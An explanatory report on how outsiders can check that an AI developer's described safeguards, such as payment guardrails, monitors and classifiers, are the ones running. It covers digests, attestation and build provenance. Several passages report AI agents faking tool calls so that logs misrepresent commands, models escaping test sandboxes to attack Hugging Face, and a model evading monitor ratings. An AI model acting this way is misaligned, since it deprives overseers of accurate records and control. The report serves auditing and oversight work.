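# Verifying that claims about deployed AI safety controls match the running software

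## The gap between a described safeguard and the running software

Companies that build AI systems usually publish some account of how they keep those systems safe. A developer may write that a filter blocks requests for weapon designs, or that an agent cannot spend money without permission. These safeguards are software that the developer installs, configures and updates on machines it controls. Customers, regulators and researchers can read the account, but in most cases they cannot inspect the software. Verifying a deployed safety control means finding evidence, checkable by people outside the company, that the safeguard described is the one running.

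Checking a described safeguard against the running software is hardest for agent systems, which combine a model with the program, prompts, tools, settings and permissions through which it acts. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They found that 23 of the products were fully closed source, and they found no public information for 135 of 240 entries about safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that developers vary widely in how much they share about safeguards and monitoring.

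A company can publish a safety policy without following it. OpenAI's rules call for extra protections once it designates a model "High" risk, including protections against deceptive behaviour by the model during heavy internal use. Fortune (2026) reported in July that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented these protections, and that safety experts had made a similar complaint in February. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that users, policymakers, investors and insurers need reliable ways to check whether promised safeguards exist.

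### A travel-booking agent and its parts

Suppose a travel company has an agent that books trips, and its developer says that guardrail version 1.4 holds every payment above 500 dollars for human approval. Real products have similar safeguards. For example, ChatGPT Agent requires the user's approval at checkout, according to Staufer and colleagues. A customer who relies on the travel company's claim must accept an argument with seven premises, which starts with the exact meaning of the claim and ends with a guardrail that works.

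The agent runs in a loop. A customer asks for a weekend in Lisbon, and the program that runs the agent sends this request to the model with a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. The model computes its reply from its weights, a very large set of numbers that training produced. Part of the reply names a tool, such as a flight search. The program runs the search, returns the results to the model and repeats the cycle until the model proposes a payment of, say, 640 dollars to an airline. The guardrail code should then read the amount, look up the limit in a separate rules file, find that it is 500 dollars, and hold the payment until a person approves it. Only then should the program contact the payment service. The payment service and the airline's booking system belong to other companies, and perhaps the servers that run the model do too.

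Engineers call everything around the model the harness. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) gives the formula "Agent = Model + Harness". *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides the harness into eight components that a developer can configure and version independently, including tools, memory, sandboxing and permissions. Sandboxing limits what the agent's code can reach, while permissions determine what the agent may do within those limits without asking. If an agent uses the ordinary payment tool to spend 640 dollars that it should not have spent, the failure is in the permissions, because the agent never left the sandbox. If a developer describes only "a security layer", readers cannot tell whether that means sandboxing or permissions.

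The same paper distinguishes instructions that the model reads from rules that other code enforces. If the booking agent's developer had put "ask before spending more than 500 dollars" only in the system prompt, the model might comply nearly always, but nothing would stop the payment when it didn't.

A safety result for the model also cannot stand in for one about the whole system. Gertler and colleagues cite an evaluation that OpenAI developed after a security incident in July 2026. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise computers outside their assigned task could fall more than 100-fold under a production harness and system prompt, compared with its research set-up. The figure applies only to that evaluation, but it suggests how much can depend on parts that a customer never sees.

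### Six ways the statement can be false

In the simplest failure, the complete and correct file for version 1.4 of the guardrail is on the server, but the program sends payments to the payment service without calling the guardrail. In another, the program calls the guardrail, but someone has changed the guardrail's code, perhaps to exempt airlines, and left the version label at 1.4. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system designed to address both failures.

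The limit is set in the rules file, so an employee can raise it from 500 to 5,000 dollars without changing the guardrail. An inspector who read the code would still find exactly version 1.4. Gertler and colleagues point out that a description written at release becomes outdated in this way whenever a permission policy changes separately from the release.

The guardrail may also apply only to test accounts, so that reviewers and auditors see payments stop at 500 dollars but ordinary customers do not. This can happen innocently, for example when nobody finishes a gradual rollout. Differences between routes into the same model are common in any case. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) note in *Silent Updates* that Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters to OpenAI models by default, and that OpenAI's own programming interface (API) lacks these filters. Testing a model through one route therefore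 reveals little about the safeguards on the other.

A statement that was true when an auditor checked it can also become false later. A developer might replace version 1.4 with something weaker a week after the audit, without changing the product's name. Abraham and Bucknall traced the identifier "deepseek-chat", which the Chinese company DeepSeek kept constant for customers while the model behind it went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. In what security researchers call a rug-pull attack, a tool changes after passing review but is still trusted because of that review.

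Finally, there may be a second payment route. Suppose the hotel-booking tool stores the customer's card and charges it directly. The guardrail then stops every large payment that reaches it, but hotel bills of any size bypass it. Such a system lacks what engineers call complete mediation, which means that every relevant action passes through the guardrail. The word "every" in the developer's sentence is accurate only if the system has this property.

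### Deceit, error and compromise

Any of these six failures can happen because the developer lies, the developer makes a mistake, or someone else tampers with the system. The cause matters a great deal to whoever designs a check, though it may not matter much to the customer whose card is charged 640 dollars.

Sahara AI's web page *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents, and What (Not) to Trust from It* illustrates deceit with a fictional investment assistant. Its makers advertise fact-checked, neutral answers, but they have switched off the fact-checker and used the system prompt to instruct the model to urge people to buy their own company's shares.

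One well-documented gap arose from error. Anthropic runs classifiers, which are programs that sort text by content, to block help with biological weapons. In August 2026 the company disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 these classifiers had not run on any traffic through the platforms where it gathers human feedback on its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A flag meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so flagged conversations reached no reviewer. The case combines two failures from the booking agent example, a changed setting and an unguarded route.

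Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. However, its February risk report, published during the eleven-month gap, did not cover the feedback platforms and rated the risk as very low. A developer can therefore be wrong about its safeguards even when it describes them in good faith. Anthropic has since corrected the rating to low, and says the discovery makes it more likely that there are other such problems it does not know about.

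A few contractors at outside vendors compromised the same platforms. They exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential for calling models directly, and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could access Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, running without the blocking classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip.

The agent itself may also interfere with a safeguard or its records. Gertler and colleagues cite an independent investigation of the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, in which agents under evaluation shared techniques for faking tool calls, so that the recorded command differed from the one that ran. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some spoofing, all of it small in scale. An agent with enough access could likewise disable an approval rule and leave the change out of the record.

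Reading the developer's internal logs can expose an honest mistake, unless the mistake also stopped the logging. Logs are weaker evidence against a developer willing to fabricate them, and they can mislead everyone, including the developer, if an intruder or the agent has falsified them. Unannounced test bookings from an ordinary account have a fair chance of revealing an accidentally raised limit, but a dishonest developer who recognises the tester can turn the guardrail on for that account.

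### Digests and signatures

Most technical methods of verification depend on two tools from cryptography. One is the digest, a short value that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 64 characters. The digest of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop to the sentence produces a digest that begins ef537f25 and has no visible relation to the first. Anyone who runs the function on the same text gets the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files that share one.

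A digest therefore serves as a compact check on identity. If the travel company publishes the digest of its rules file, and an employee then changes 500 to 5,000, the digest of the new file will no longer match. The company can do this for confidential files as well, since the digest does not let a reader reconstruct the contents. (A very short file is an exception, because a reader can hash every plausible version and see which one fits.)

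A digest alone does not identify who published it, so the developer adds a digital signature. The developer computes the digest of the guardrail file and signs it with a private key, which is kept secret. Anyone may have the matching public key. A customer who downloads the file computes the digest again and checks it against the signature using the public key. The check succeeds only if the holder of the private key signed exactly that digest. An intruder who swaps the file changes its digest and cannot produce a new signature without the private key. Jin and colleagues tested the simplest form of tampering by altering one random byte of a signed document 100 times, and the signature check failed every time.

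Signatures thus work well against outsiders who lack the key. They do little against a dishonest developer, who can sign a weakened guardrail as easily as a sound one, or a careless developer, who may sign the wrong file without noticing. It can also be unclear which file to hash. A verifier, meaning whoever checks the evidence, might somehow obtain the digest of the guardrail file on the travel company's server and compare it with the published digest for version 1.4.

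| Failure | Result for the guardrail file | What the verifier would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped guardrail | Match | Evidence that the program called the guardrail for this payment |
| Altered code | Mismatch | Nothing further |
| Changed limit | Match | The digest of the rules file |
| Test accounts only | Match where the guardrail runs | Evidence from ordinary customers' sessions |
| Replacement a week later | Match until the change | A new check after the change |
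| Second payment route | Match | A full account of the ways the agent can pay |

Altered code is the only discrepancy that comparing digests reveals immediately. The comparison also assumes a trustworthy digest from a machine that belongs to someone else, which is the hardest part to obtain.

Special hardware can supply one. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area that protects running code and data from the machine's operator. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes how the hardware encrypts data before storing them in memory and decrypts them only for computation, which keeps them protected even if an attacker controls the operating system. When a program loads, the hardware also records its digest, called a measurement, and signs it with a key that the operator cannot use at will. Remote attestation is the procedure by which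 a distant verifier checks this signed measurement against a reference value, the measurement to expect if the right software is loaded. For its demonstration agent, Sahara AI publishes a reference value that begins 998908e2. Developers can use the same hardware when they turn source code into a finished program: in an attested build, the secure hardware signs a record of which inputs went in and which output came out. The verifier still has to trust somebody, but it is now the maker of the hardware or the cloud company that runs it. (The word "attestation" has a looser use as well. RAND applies it to assurances about almost any property of an AI system, including fairness and performance.)

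### Why a hosted service is harder to check

A customer who downloads a program has the file. They can compute its digest and compare it with the digest of other people's copies, pay an expert to reverse-engineer the program, and keep the copy in case next month's version behaves differently. The developer cannot change how that copy behaves unless the program updates itself or depends on a remote service.

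The travel agent's customer can see only a web page and its answers. If the customer tries to book the 640-dollar flight and sees a request for approval, they learn that some check ran for that account and that payment at that moment. The same request would appear if the guardrail were version 1.2, if hotel payments went unchecked, or if the developer planned to remove the limit the next morning. Publishing the digest of version 1.4 does not help much, because the digest would be accurate for the published file, but the customer cannot compute the digest of the file on the server.

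Providers of the underlying models leave outsiders in the same position. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that offer their models through an API. Seven published quantitative safety results, and none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the system answering a request was the one described in the safety report. Replies include a model name, but the provider supplies it.

Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, came closest to being an exception in their sample. It identifies each deployment by a digest of its contents and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator can note the digest and request the same version later. Abraham and Bucknall consider this enough to verify that the two versions are identical bit for bit. That seems slightly too generous, at least for a customer who never receives the file, because the digest also comes from Replicate and the customer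 has to trust the company to label its deployments correctly.

Handing over the files would solve part of the problem, but system prompts and other parts of an agent are proprietary, which gives developers reason to refuse. Jin and colleagues think it is unrealistic to require developers to run their agents openly for public audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that many details should often stay confidential and proposes that independent auditors examine them instead.

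Even a fully cooperative travel company could open only its own part of the system to inspection. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index rely on three model families (GPT, Claude and Gemini), and that individual developers often control only some of the models, tools and processes involved. The travel company might prove which guardrail it had loaded but still have to trust another company's statement about which model had proposed the payment.

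## What a safety claim must state before it can be checked

Before digests or attestation can help, the travel company has to make a claim that evidence could contradict. If it had advertised only that "our agent has spending safeguards", customers could hardly prove this false. A line in the system prompt telling the model to be careful with money would make it true, and so would a spending limit of 50,000 dollars.

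Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, made the same demand of AI developers in general. Many developers had adopted ethics principles, but these were not binding, and outsiders often could not tell whether developers followed them. Brundage and colleagues therefore asked for "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments. This is a looser standard than formal verification in computer science, which seeks a mathematical proof. They expected evidence to make most claims more or less likely without settling them, and accepted that some important claims cannot be verified. The evidence could come from institutions such as outside auditors, from software such as audit trails, or from secure hardware.

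A claim about a running service needs more detail than this definition requires, because the service can change from day to day and differ between customers. To be checkable, the claim must state which artifacts, settings, users, period and actions it covers, and what evidence would show it to be false.

### Rewriting "our agent has spending safeguards"

A company can start its safety claim with the action that should happen. "Our agent asks before making large payments" includes the action, but it doesn't define "large", and "asks" may refer only to an instruction that the model reads. "The guardrail holds every payment above 500 dollars until the account holder approves it" gives the threshold and identifies what stops the payment.

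The claim still doesn't define a payment, so it is unclear whether an agent breaks the rule by buying a 640-dollar flight in two charges of 320 dollars. The company could define a payment as a single charge, which permits the split purchase, or as the total for a booking, which is harder to enforce because the guardrail has to track earlier charges. An auditor could check either definition. Customers may think the single-charge definition is too weak, but they can see that it allows split purchases.

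The claim must also give digests of the guardrail's code, the rules file and the program that should call the guardrail, because a version number is only a label that the company controls. It should name the model and state any settings stored outside these files, such as whether the guardrail blocks payments or only logs them, and what happens if it crashes. If the program lets payments through during a crash, the safeguard stops working even though every file still matches its digest.

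"All customers" should include people who book through the phone app or a partner's website, unless the claim openly excludes them. The claim also needs a start date and a rule for when it ends. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows how quickly a description can become outdated. A system card is a developer's published account of a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic published this one on 9 June and revised it on 11 June, partly because the original described the initial version of its safeguards around the development of frontier language models. According to the change log, the safeguard now hands requests to one of Anthropic's Opus models. The log is good practice, but anyone who cites the card still has to say which version they mean.

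Finally, the company says what would prove it wrong. The finished claim might read:

> Guardrail version 1.4 holds any single charge above 500 US dollars that our booking agent attempts, until the account holder approves it. This applies to every customer and every tool, from 1 December 2026 until we publish a notice of change. If the guardrail fails, no payment goes out. The attached list names the model and gives the digests of the guardrail, the rules file and the program that calls them. This statement is false if one charge above 500 dollars goes through without approval, or if one payment server runs files not on the list.

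Customers could find an unapproved charge on their own card statements without the company's help. A statement with no such charge proves much less, because the customer may never have asked for anything expensive.

Adding detail to a claim gives the company more chances to be wrong in public, and some details help attackers. For example, a fraudster who knows the limit can aim for charges of 499 dollars. OpenAI gives a similar reason for publishing only summaries of its internal safeguards reports. A company making a safety claim can partly address this concern by publishing only the digests of confidential files.

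### What software evidence can reach

The rewritten statement combines several types of claim, and software evidence supports some of them much better than others. An identity claim is about which files are running, for example that the payment servers have loaded the listed copy of version 1.4. Digests, signatures and remote attestation are used to check this type of claim.

A coverage claim is about which users, actions and times a safeguard applies to. Software can provide good evidence for such a claim if the company designs the system so that payments can leave by only one route, or if every payment carries a record from the guardrail. But the guardrail's records can include every payment that went through it and still miss payments made by a route nobody listed, such as the hotel tool.

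An effectiveness claim is about whether a safeguard achieves its purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains one about "dots", always-on agents that use the GPT-6 Astra model to handle email and other recurring work. OpenAI tested whether malicious emails could induce dots to take unauthorised actions, such as diverting payments. In each of 100 runs, the agent received 500 simulated emails, including 166 attacks, and OpenAI recorded no successful attack. A digest of the tested configuration could link this result to the version that customers use, but it could not show that real attacks would also fail.

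The configuration matters because OpenAI kept changing it. After human testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked users for confirmation, OpenAI updated the agents' confirmation policies and retested selected scenarios. It is hard to apply a test result to the product without knowing which confirmation policy was in force during the test.

Claims about company procedure describe what people do, such as two engineers reviewing every change to the rules file. Software can record two signatures, but it cannot show that either engineer read the change. OpenAI says its internal monitoring of Astra alerts staff who can stop a task. Logs might show that the alert went out and the task stopped, but an auditor would probably need interviews and past cases to judge whether staff usually make sensible decisions.

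### The argument from claim to working guardrail

The customer needs all seven premises below to conclude that a 640-dollar payment will wait for approval. The right-hand column lists the failures from the booking example that each premise, if true, would rule out.

| Premise | Failures ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1. The claim names the exact artifacts. | None by itself |
| 2. The company built them from the reviewed source code. | Altered code, if the change came between review and build |
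| 3. The answering service loaded them with the stated settings. | Altered code on the server; changed limit |
| 4. All users get publicly recorded versions. | Test accounts only; an unannounced replacement |
| 5. Every covered action passed through the guardrail. | Skipped guardrail; second payment route |
| 6. The model is the one that the developer evaluated. | None of the six |
| 7. The guardrail does what the claim says. | None of the six |

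The other checks have nothing to compare unless the claim names the artifacts, though naming them does not itself prevent any failure. Public records can reveal a replacement, but they do not prevent the company from openly switching to something weaker, so someone has to read them.

None of the six failures involves the model, but the company tested the whole agent with one particular model, and a different one might be more inclined to split a purchase into charges below the limit. Some products are also built to switch models. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Cyber Safety*, automated classifiers send high-risk requests for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to Claude Opus 4.8, and said they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The claim for such a product should name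 every model that may answer and the conditions for switching between them.

The seventh premise can fail even when the others hold. Suppose the guardrail enforces a 500-dollar limit but compares amounts without checking the currency. It would then allow a fare of 480 pounds, although that costs more than 500 dollars. The error is in the reviewed code itself, so it occurs even when that code is running with the right settings for every customer.

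If a verifier were 95% confident in each of the seven premises, and the doubts were independent, they should be about 70% confident that all seven are true. Raising confidence in the third premise to 99.9%, perhaps with secure hardware, would raise that figure only to about 73%. These numbers are invented, and assuming independence is probably too pessimistic, since a careless company is likely to fail in several places at once. A false premise might also be harmless, for example if an unrecorded version of the guardrail is stricter than the recorded one. Still, very strong evidence for one premise gives little assurance to a customer who has weak evidence for the others.

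### A safeguard description from 2026

In the overview of its GPT-6 Astra card, published on 3 September 2026, OpenAI says it applies "misalignment monitoring" to "all tool-using inference" in the version of Astra it offers to customers. In other words, whenever a customer's task lets the model use tools, some system watches for behaviour that conflicts with what the model should be doing.

The sentence is specific about actions and users. Because it uses the word "all", a single unmonitored task with tools would make the claim false. It is less specific about artifacts, because it names the model but not a version of the monitor. OpenAI adds that the system "parallels" its internal one, which could mean identical code or a similar design.

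A claim of "monitoring" must also specify what the monitor does, since it might stop an action before it happens or read the transcript an hour later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) explained that the company's internal monitoring was then asynchronous, meaning that it did not run in step with the model's actions, and therefore did not prevent harm. For dots, the September card describes a production monitor that assigns priorities to problems and pages the security team for the most urgent. In OpenAI's tests, the model had some success at avoiding the top-priority rating. A customer who read only the sentence in the overview could not tell which problems would bring a human response.

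The period the September sentence covers is open-ended. OpenAI updated the September card several times that month, and on 17 November it released the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for newer models. The September sentence does not automatically apply to those models. A customer could not tell an unmonitored task from a monitored one that raised no alarm, but OpenAI's staff could presumably find an unmonitored task in their logs. The sentence therefore fits Brundage and colleagues' definition of a verifiable claim, though outsiders have little means of testing it.

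The same card describes Auto-review, a control more like the travel company's guardrail. A second model examines certain commands that would run outside the agent's sandbox, blocks those it classifies as unsafe, and tells the agent not to try anything similar. OpenAI tested it on 30 synthetic cases for each category of harm, including spending money or making agreements without sufficient approval. OpenAI also replayed 5,000 real requests from employees' agents to see how often the reviewer refused them.

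This account is more useful than the general sentence on monitoring, because it explains what the safeguard does and how OpenAI measured it. But "certain commands" is too vague for a reader to tell whether a purchase through a connected shopping site is covered. The reviewer also relies on judgement, whereas the travel company's guardrail compares a number with a limit. If the reviewer allows a 640-dollar payment, the customer cannot easily tell whether it malfunctioned or decided that the user had given permission. A checkable claim about this type of safeguard would probably have to give a rate, such as the share of a published set of forbidden payments that the safeguard blocks. OpenAI does not expect the reviewer to score 100% on its test set, because many of the cases are deliberately borderline.

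A safety claim can be ambiguous when it refers to an earlier product. Anthropic describes the biological safeguards of Claude Fable 5.1 as the same ones it deployed with an earlier model. "The same" could mean identical files, or the same design with retrained classifiers. Matching digests would establish that the files are identical.

### Disputes over what was running

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed a new instruction in its system prompt, which xAI let them read. The instruction told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin replied that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation (Fortune, 2025).

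On 14 May someone changed the prompt again, and Grok began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the change was unauthorised and broke internal policies. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made it bypassed the company's review process. The claim "we review all prompt changes" would have been false that day, even though a review process existed. xAI promised stricter checks and a 24-hour monitoring team. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, and IT-Online quoted it as saying that the public could review every change there.

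Two months later Grok posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI blamed prompt text that included a line about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". The software developer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that this line did not appear in the history of the published prompts. xAI updated the public copy by hand, and Willison recommended that it publish each new prompt automatically on deployment. A forgotten update and concealment would explain the gap equally well. Either way, the public copy was not a reliable record of what Grok had received, and outsiders learned of the missing line only because xAI quoted it. Willison (2025) noted that xAI shared the details on GitHub when it adjusted the prompt again that July.

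Asking the chatbot does not settle the matter either. Willison passed on a report that Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version, refused to reveal its prompt, then added two corrections. The refusal might have been a display fault, and a prompt that Heavy appeared to reveal might have been the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, found by searching. He concluded that nobody outside the company could be sure.

The February 2026 complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex depended on how to interpret OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published policy on severe risks. OpenAI was treating the model as its first with "High" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the framework therefore required extra protections against deceptive behaviour by the model. OpenAI had apparently released the model without them. If so, it may have broken a new California law that requires large developers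 to follow their own safety frameworks.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI was confident it had complied. In the system card, OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said the model had not shown such autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no robust test for autonomy and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the original wording did not look ambiguous to him.

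In the card, OpenAI openly described its internal monitoring and conceded that it would not be adequate as a full safeguard against internal deployment risks. The parties disagreed about whether the policy required more, and no digest could have resolved that. OpenAI may well have always intended its reading of the policy, but it published that clarification only with the release, too late for outsiders to use it to judge the decision in advance. A checkable version of the policy would have named a test of autonomy and the score at which the safeguards became mandatory.

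The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI models under evaluation escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI said it was conducting a thorough review and would publish a technical report. By September, it was saying that the framework required safeguards for internal use of GPT-6 Astra because of the model's cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously.

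On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes. These statements concern OpenAI's testing procedures, so no evidence about the software that serves customers could confirm them. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. In August, OpenAI had admitted that experimental models bypassed its isolation controls, and said it was tightening internet access and adding monitoring. The complaint also alleges that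 OpenAI learned of the attack from the victim, days later. If that is accurate, it is strong evidence against any claim of constant oversight.

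## Signed records of how software was built

Suppose an auditor reads the source code of guardrail 1.4 and finds that it holds every charge above 500 dollars. The travel company's servers probably run something slightly different, because a build process fetches the source code, adds libraries that other people wrote and packages the result. Anyone who interferes with those steps can change the guardrail without touching the reviewed source. Intruders attacked the software company SolarWinds this way, planting a program on its build platform that inserted malicious code during each build.

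Build provenance is a signed record of the source, tools and process that produced an artifact. It is evidence for the second premise of the booking argument, that the company built the listed files from the reviewed source. The main standard is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of guidelines from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body.

### From source code to signed statement

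To release version 1.4, an engineer at the travel company asks a hosted build service to build it, specifying a repository and a version. The service's control plane, the part that customers cannot alter, fetches the matching commit, which is a saved state of the source code with its own digest. It also prepares a machine for the build. The travel company's build script then runs on that machine, perhaps downloading more libraries, and produces the guardrail file. The control plane then writes and signs a record linking these inputs to the digest of the output.

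SLSA recommends writing the record as an in-toto statement. in-toto is a general framework for describing the steps in a software supply chain. Each statement has a subject, which identifies one or more artifacts by digest, and a predicate, which contains claims about them. in-toto leaves open what those claims are, and SLSA defines a set of fields for builds. With invented values, the record for guardrail 1.4 might contain:

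| Field | Value for guardrail 1.4 |
|---|---|
| Subject | The guardrail file, with a digest beginning 4be07c19 |
| Build type | A link to a description of the standard build procedure |
| External parameters | The company's guardrail repository, version tag 1.4 |
| Resolved dependencies | Commit 91d3f0a2; a currency library and its digest |
| Builder | The identity of the hosted build service |
| Run details | Run number 2217, 24 November 2026, 10:02 to 10:06 UTC |

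The external parameters come from whoever requested the build, so under SLSA verifiers should check them and reject any they do not recognise. If the build script had an option to omit the approval step during testing, any use of that option should appear in these parameters. The list of dependencies is less reliable because SLSA requires only a best effort at completeness, even at its highest current level. A valid record may therefore omit a library that was built into the guardrail.

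The record does not cover the separate rules file, so the guardrail's provenance would still be valid if an employee raised the limit. The company could fix this by packaging the rules with the code, but it would then need a new build each time it changed the limit.

### Signing without a permanent key

A thief who copies a company's signing key can sign malware in the company's name until somebody notices. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, avoids this risk by linking signatures to identities instead of permanent keys. When the build finishes, a signing program creates a new key pair and sends the public key to Sigstore's certificate authority with an identity token. For an automated build, this token identifies the running workflow, a scripted sequence of steps such as testing and publishing a release. The authority checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key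 to that workflow.

The program signs the record and throws away the private key. According to Sigstore's *Fulcio*, the certificate is valid for only ten minutes. Sigstore also enters the digest, signature and certificate in a public log, so a verifier can later confirm when the record was signed. If an intruder signs something under the travel company's identity, the log will contain the entry, but someone has to look for it. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, long-term trust depends on people monitoring the log.

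### Checking the record against a policy

A verifier who has the guardrail file and its provenance first checks the signature and the signer's identity. The verifier next computes the file's digest and compares it with the subject of the record. The verifier then compares the builder, the repository and the external parameters with a policy written in advance, for example "accept only files that this build service made from the travel company's guardrail repository".

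Without a policy, the first two checks prove very little. An impostor could copy the guardrail's code, delete the limit, run the build on the same public service and receive a valid signature. The record would identify the impostor's repository, but a program that looked only for a valid signature would accept the file. The Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy* recommends asking whether a file matches the expected provenance from the expected repository and workflow.

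The producer can publish the policy through an authenticated channel, or the consumer can base it on the first version of a package, accepting that version and investigating any later change in provenance. The second approach needs no help from the producer, but it gives no protection if the first version was already bad.

### The SLSA build levels

A record is only as trustworthy as the service that wrote it. SLSA's *Build* therefore defines levels for the build process, starting at L0, which has no requirements.

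| Level | What it adds | Whom it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A record of how the package was built, possibly unsigned | Staff who make mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
| L2 | A hosted service that generates and signs the record | People who alter the file after the build, and employees who would not risk an explicit attack |
| L3 | Isolation between builds, and signing secrets that the build steps cannot reach | Insiders, holders of stolen credentials and other users of the service who tamper during the build |

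At L1, anyone can forge the record. At L2, forgery requires a deliberate attack, which may still be easy. At L3, an attacker has to exploit a vulnerability that is beyond the ability of most adversaries, according to SLSA. L3 still does not protect against a malicious administrator of the build service.

The levels apply to one build at a time. Guardrail 1.4 could reach L3 even if its currency library has no provenance. SLSA chose this deliberately, because otherwise nobody could reach a level until all their suppliers had. The current version of the standard, released in November 2025, adds a separate Source Track that covers evidence of how a commit came about, including who reviewed it (SLSA, 2025). This matters for the booking example because a build record alone identifies the source but doesn't show that anyone reviewed it.

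No SLSA level protects customers from a travel company that means to deceive them. SLSA states that it does not address organisations that intentionally produce malicious software. It can force malicious code into public view when a program is open source, but it offers no solution to a malicious producer of closed-source software. Provenance is therefore much better evidence against mistakes and intruders than against deceit by the producer.

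### The TanStack compromise

On 11 May 2026, an attacker published malicious versions of widely used web-development libraries from TanStack, an open-source project. TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026) reports that 84 of these versions, across 42 packages, appeared on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. The malware stole cloud and code-hosting credentials from the machines of people who installed it. It also looked for other packages the victim maintained and tried to publish infected versions of them.

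The attacker combined three known types of weakness. One automated workflow ran code from an outside contributor with the project's own privileges. This code contaminated a cache, a store of reusable files that the project's release workflow also used. When the release workflow loaded the contaminated files, the attacker's code took an identity token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), the attacker never modified the publishing workflow.

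All the malicious packages carried valid provenance records. *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), SLSA's response to the attack, explains that the records listed the correct repository, workflow and branch, and that nobody could have distinguished them from those on legitimate packages. Sigstore's short-lived certificates did not help, because the attacker had a genuine token when signing.

SLSA calls these records accurate, which is true of the fields they contained. TanStack's tests had failed, so its release workflow skipped the publishing step, and the malware published the packages by contacting npm directly. But a reader could easily take the records to mean that TanStack's normal release procedure had published the packages.

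Provenance identifies the process that made an artifact, but it does not show whether that process worked properly or whether the source code was sound. An attacker who got inside the travel company's release process in the same way could produce a guardrail that exempts airlines, and the record would still show the right repository and commit. A guardrail with the currency error described earlier, which lets through a fare of 480 pounds, would also have valid provenance because the error is in the source code.

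Arko and Asad (2026) argue in *Kettle* that ordinary build records by themselves prove only "that some system made a statement". They have a commercial interest in this argument because their company develops a tool for attested builds, in which secure hardware authenticates the record. But they accept that their own system has the same limit, since it can prove that a build used a specific commit but not that the commit is free of backdoors.

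### A guardrail package in the same campaign

The campaign, which researchers named Mini Shai-Hulud, also reached Guardrails AI, a Python framework that developers use to add checks to AI applications. NIST's *CVE-2026-45758* reproduces the maintainers' notice confirming that an attacker published a malicious version, guardrails-ai 0.10.1, at about 6 p.m. Pacific time on 11 May. This was between five and six hours after the TanStack releases. Security researchers identified the malicious version within about two hours, and PyPI, the Python package registry, quarantined the project. The maintainers found no evidence that user data had left through their own systems.

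The notice does not link the incident to TanStack, but OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, attributes it to the same worm. The entry cites Google's open-source security team for this attribution and lists a web domain that imitates TanStack's name. The attribution seems sound, since researchers at the security company Wiz found the same domain in the TanStack malware.

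Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package*, drawing on the maintainers' fuller advisory, reports that the attacker this time stole an employee's access token for GitHub, the code-hosting service, and used it to start workflows that exposed the project's publishing secrets. None of these accounts mentions whether version 0.10.1 had provenance, so this attack is a weaker test of build records than the TanStack one.

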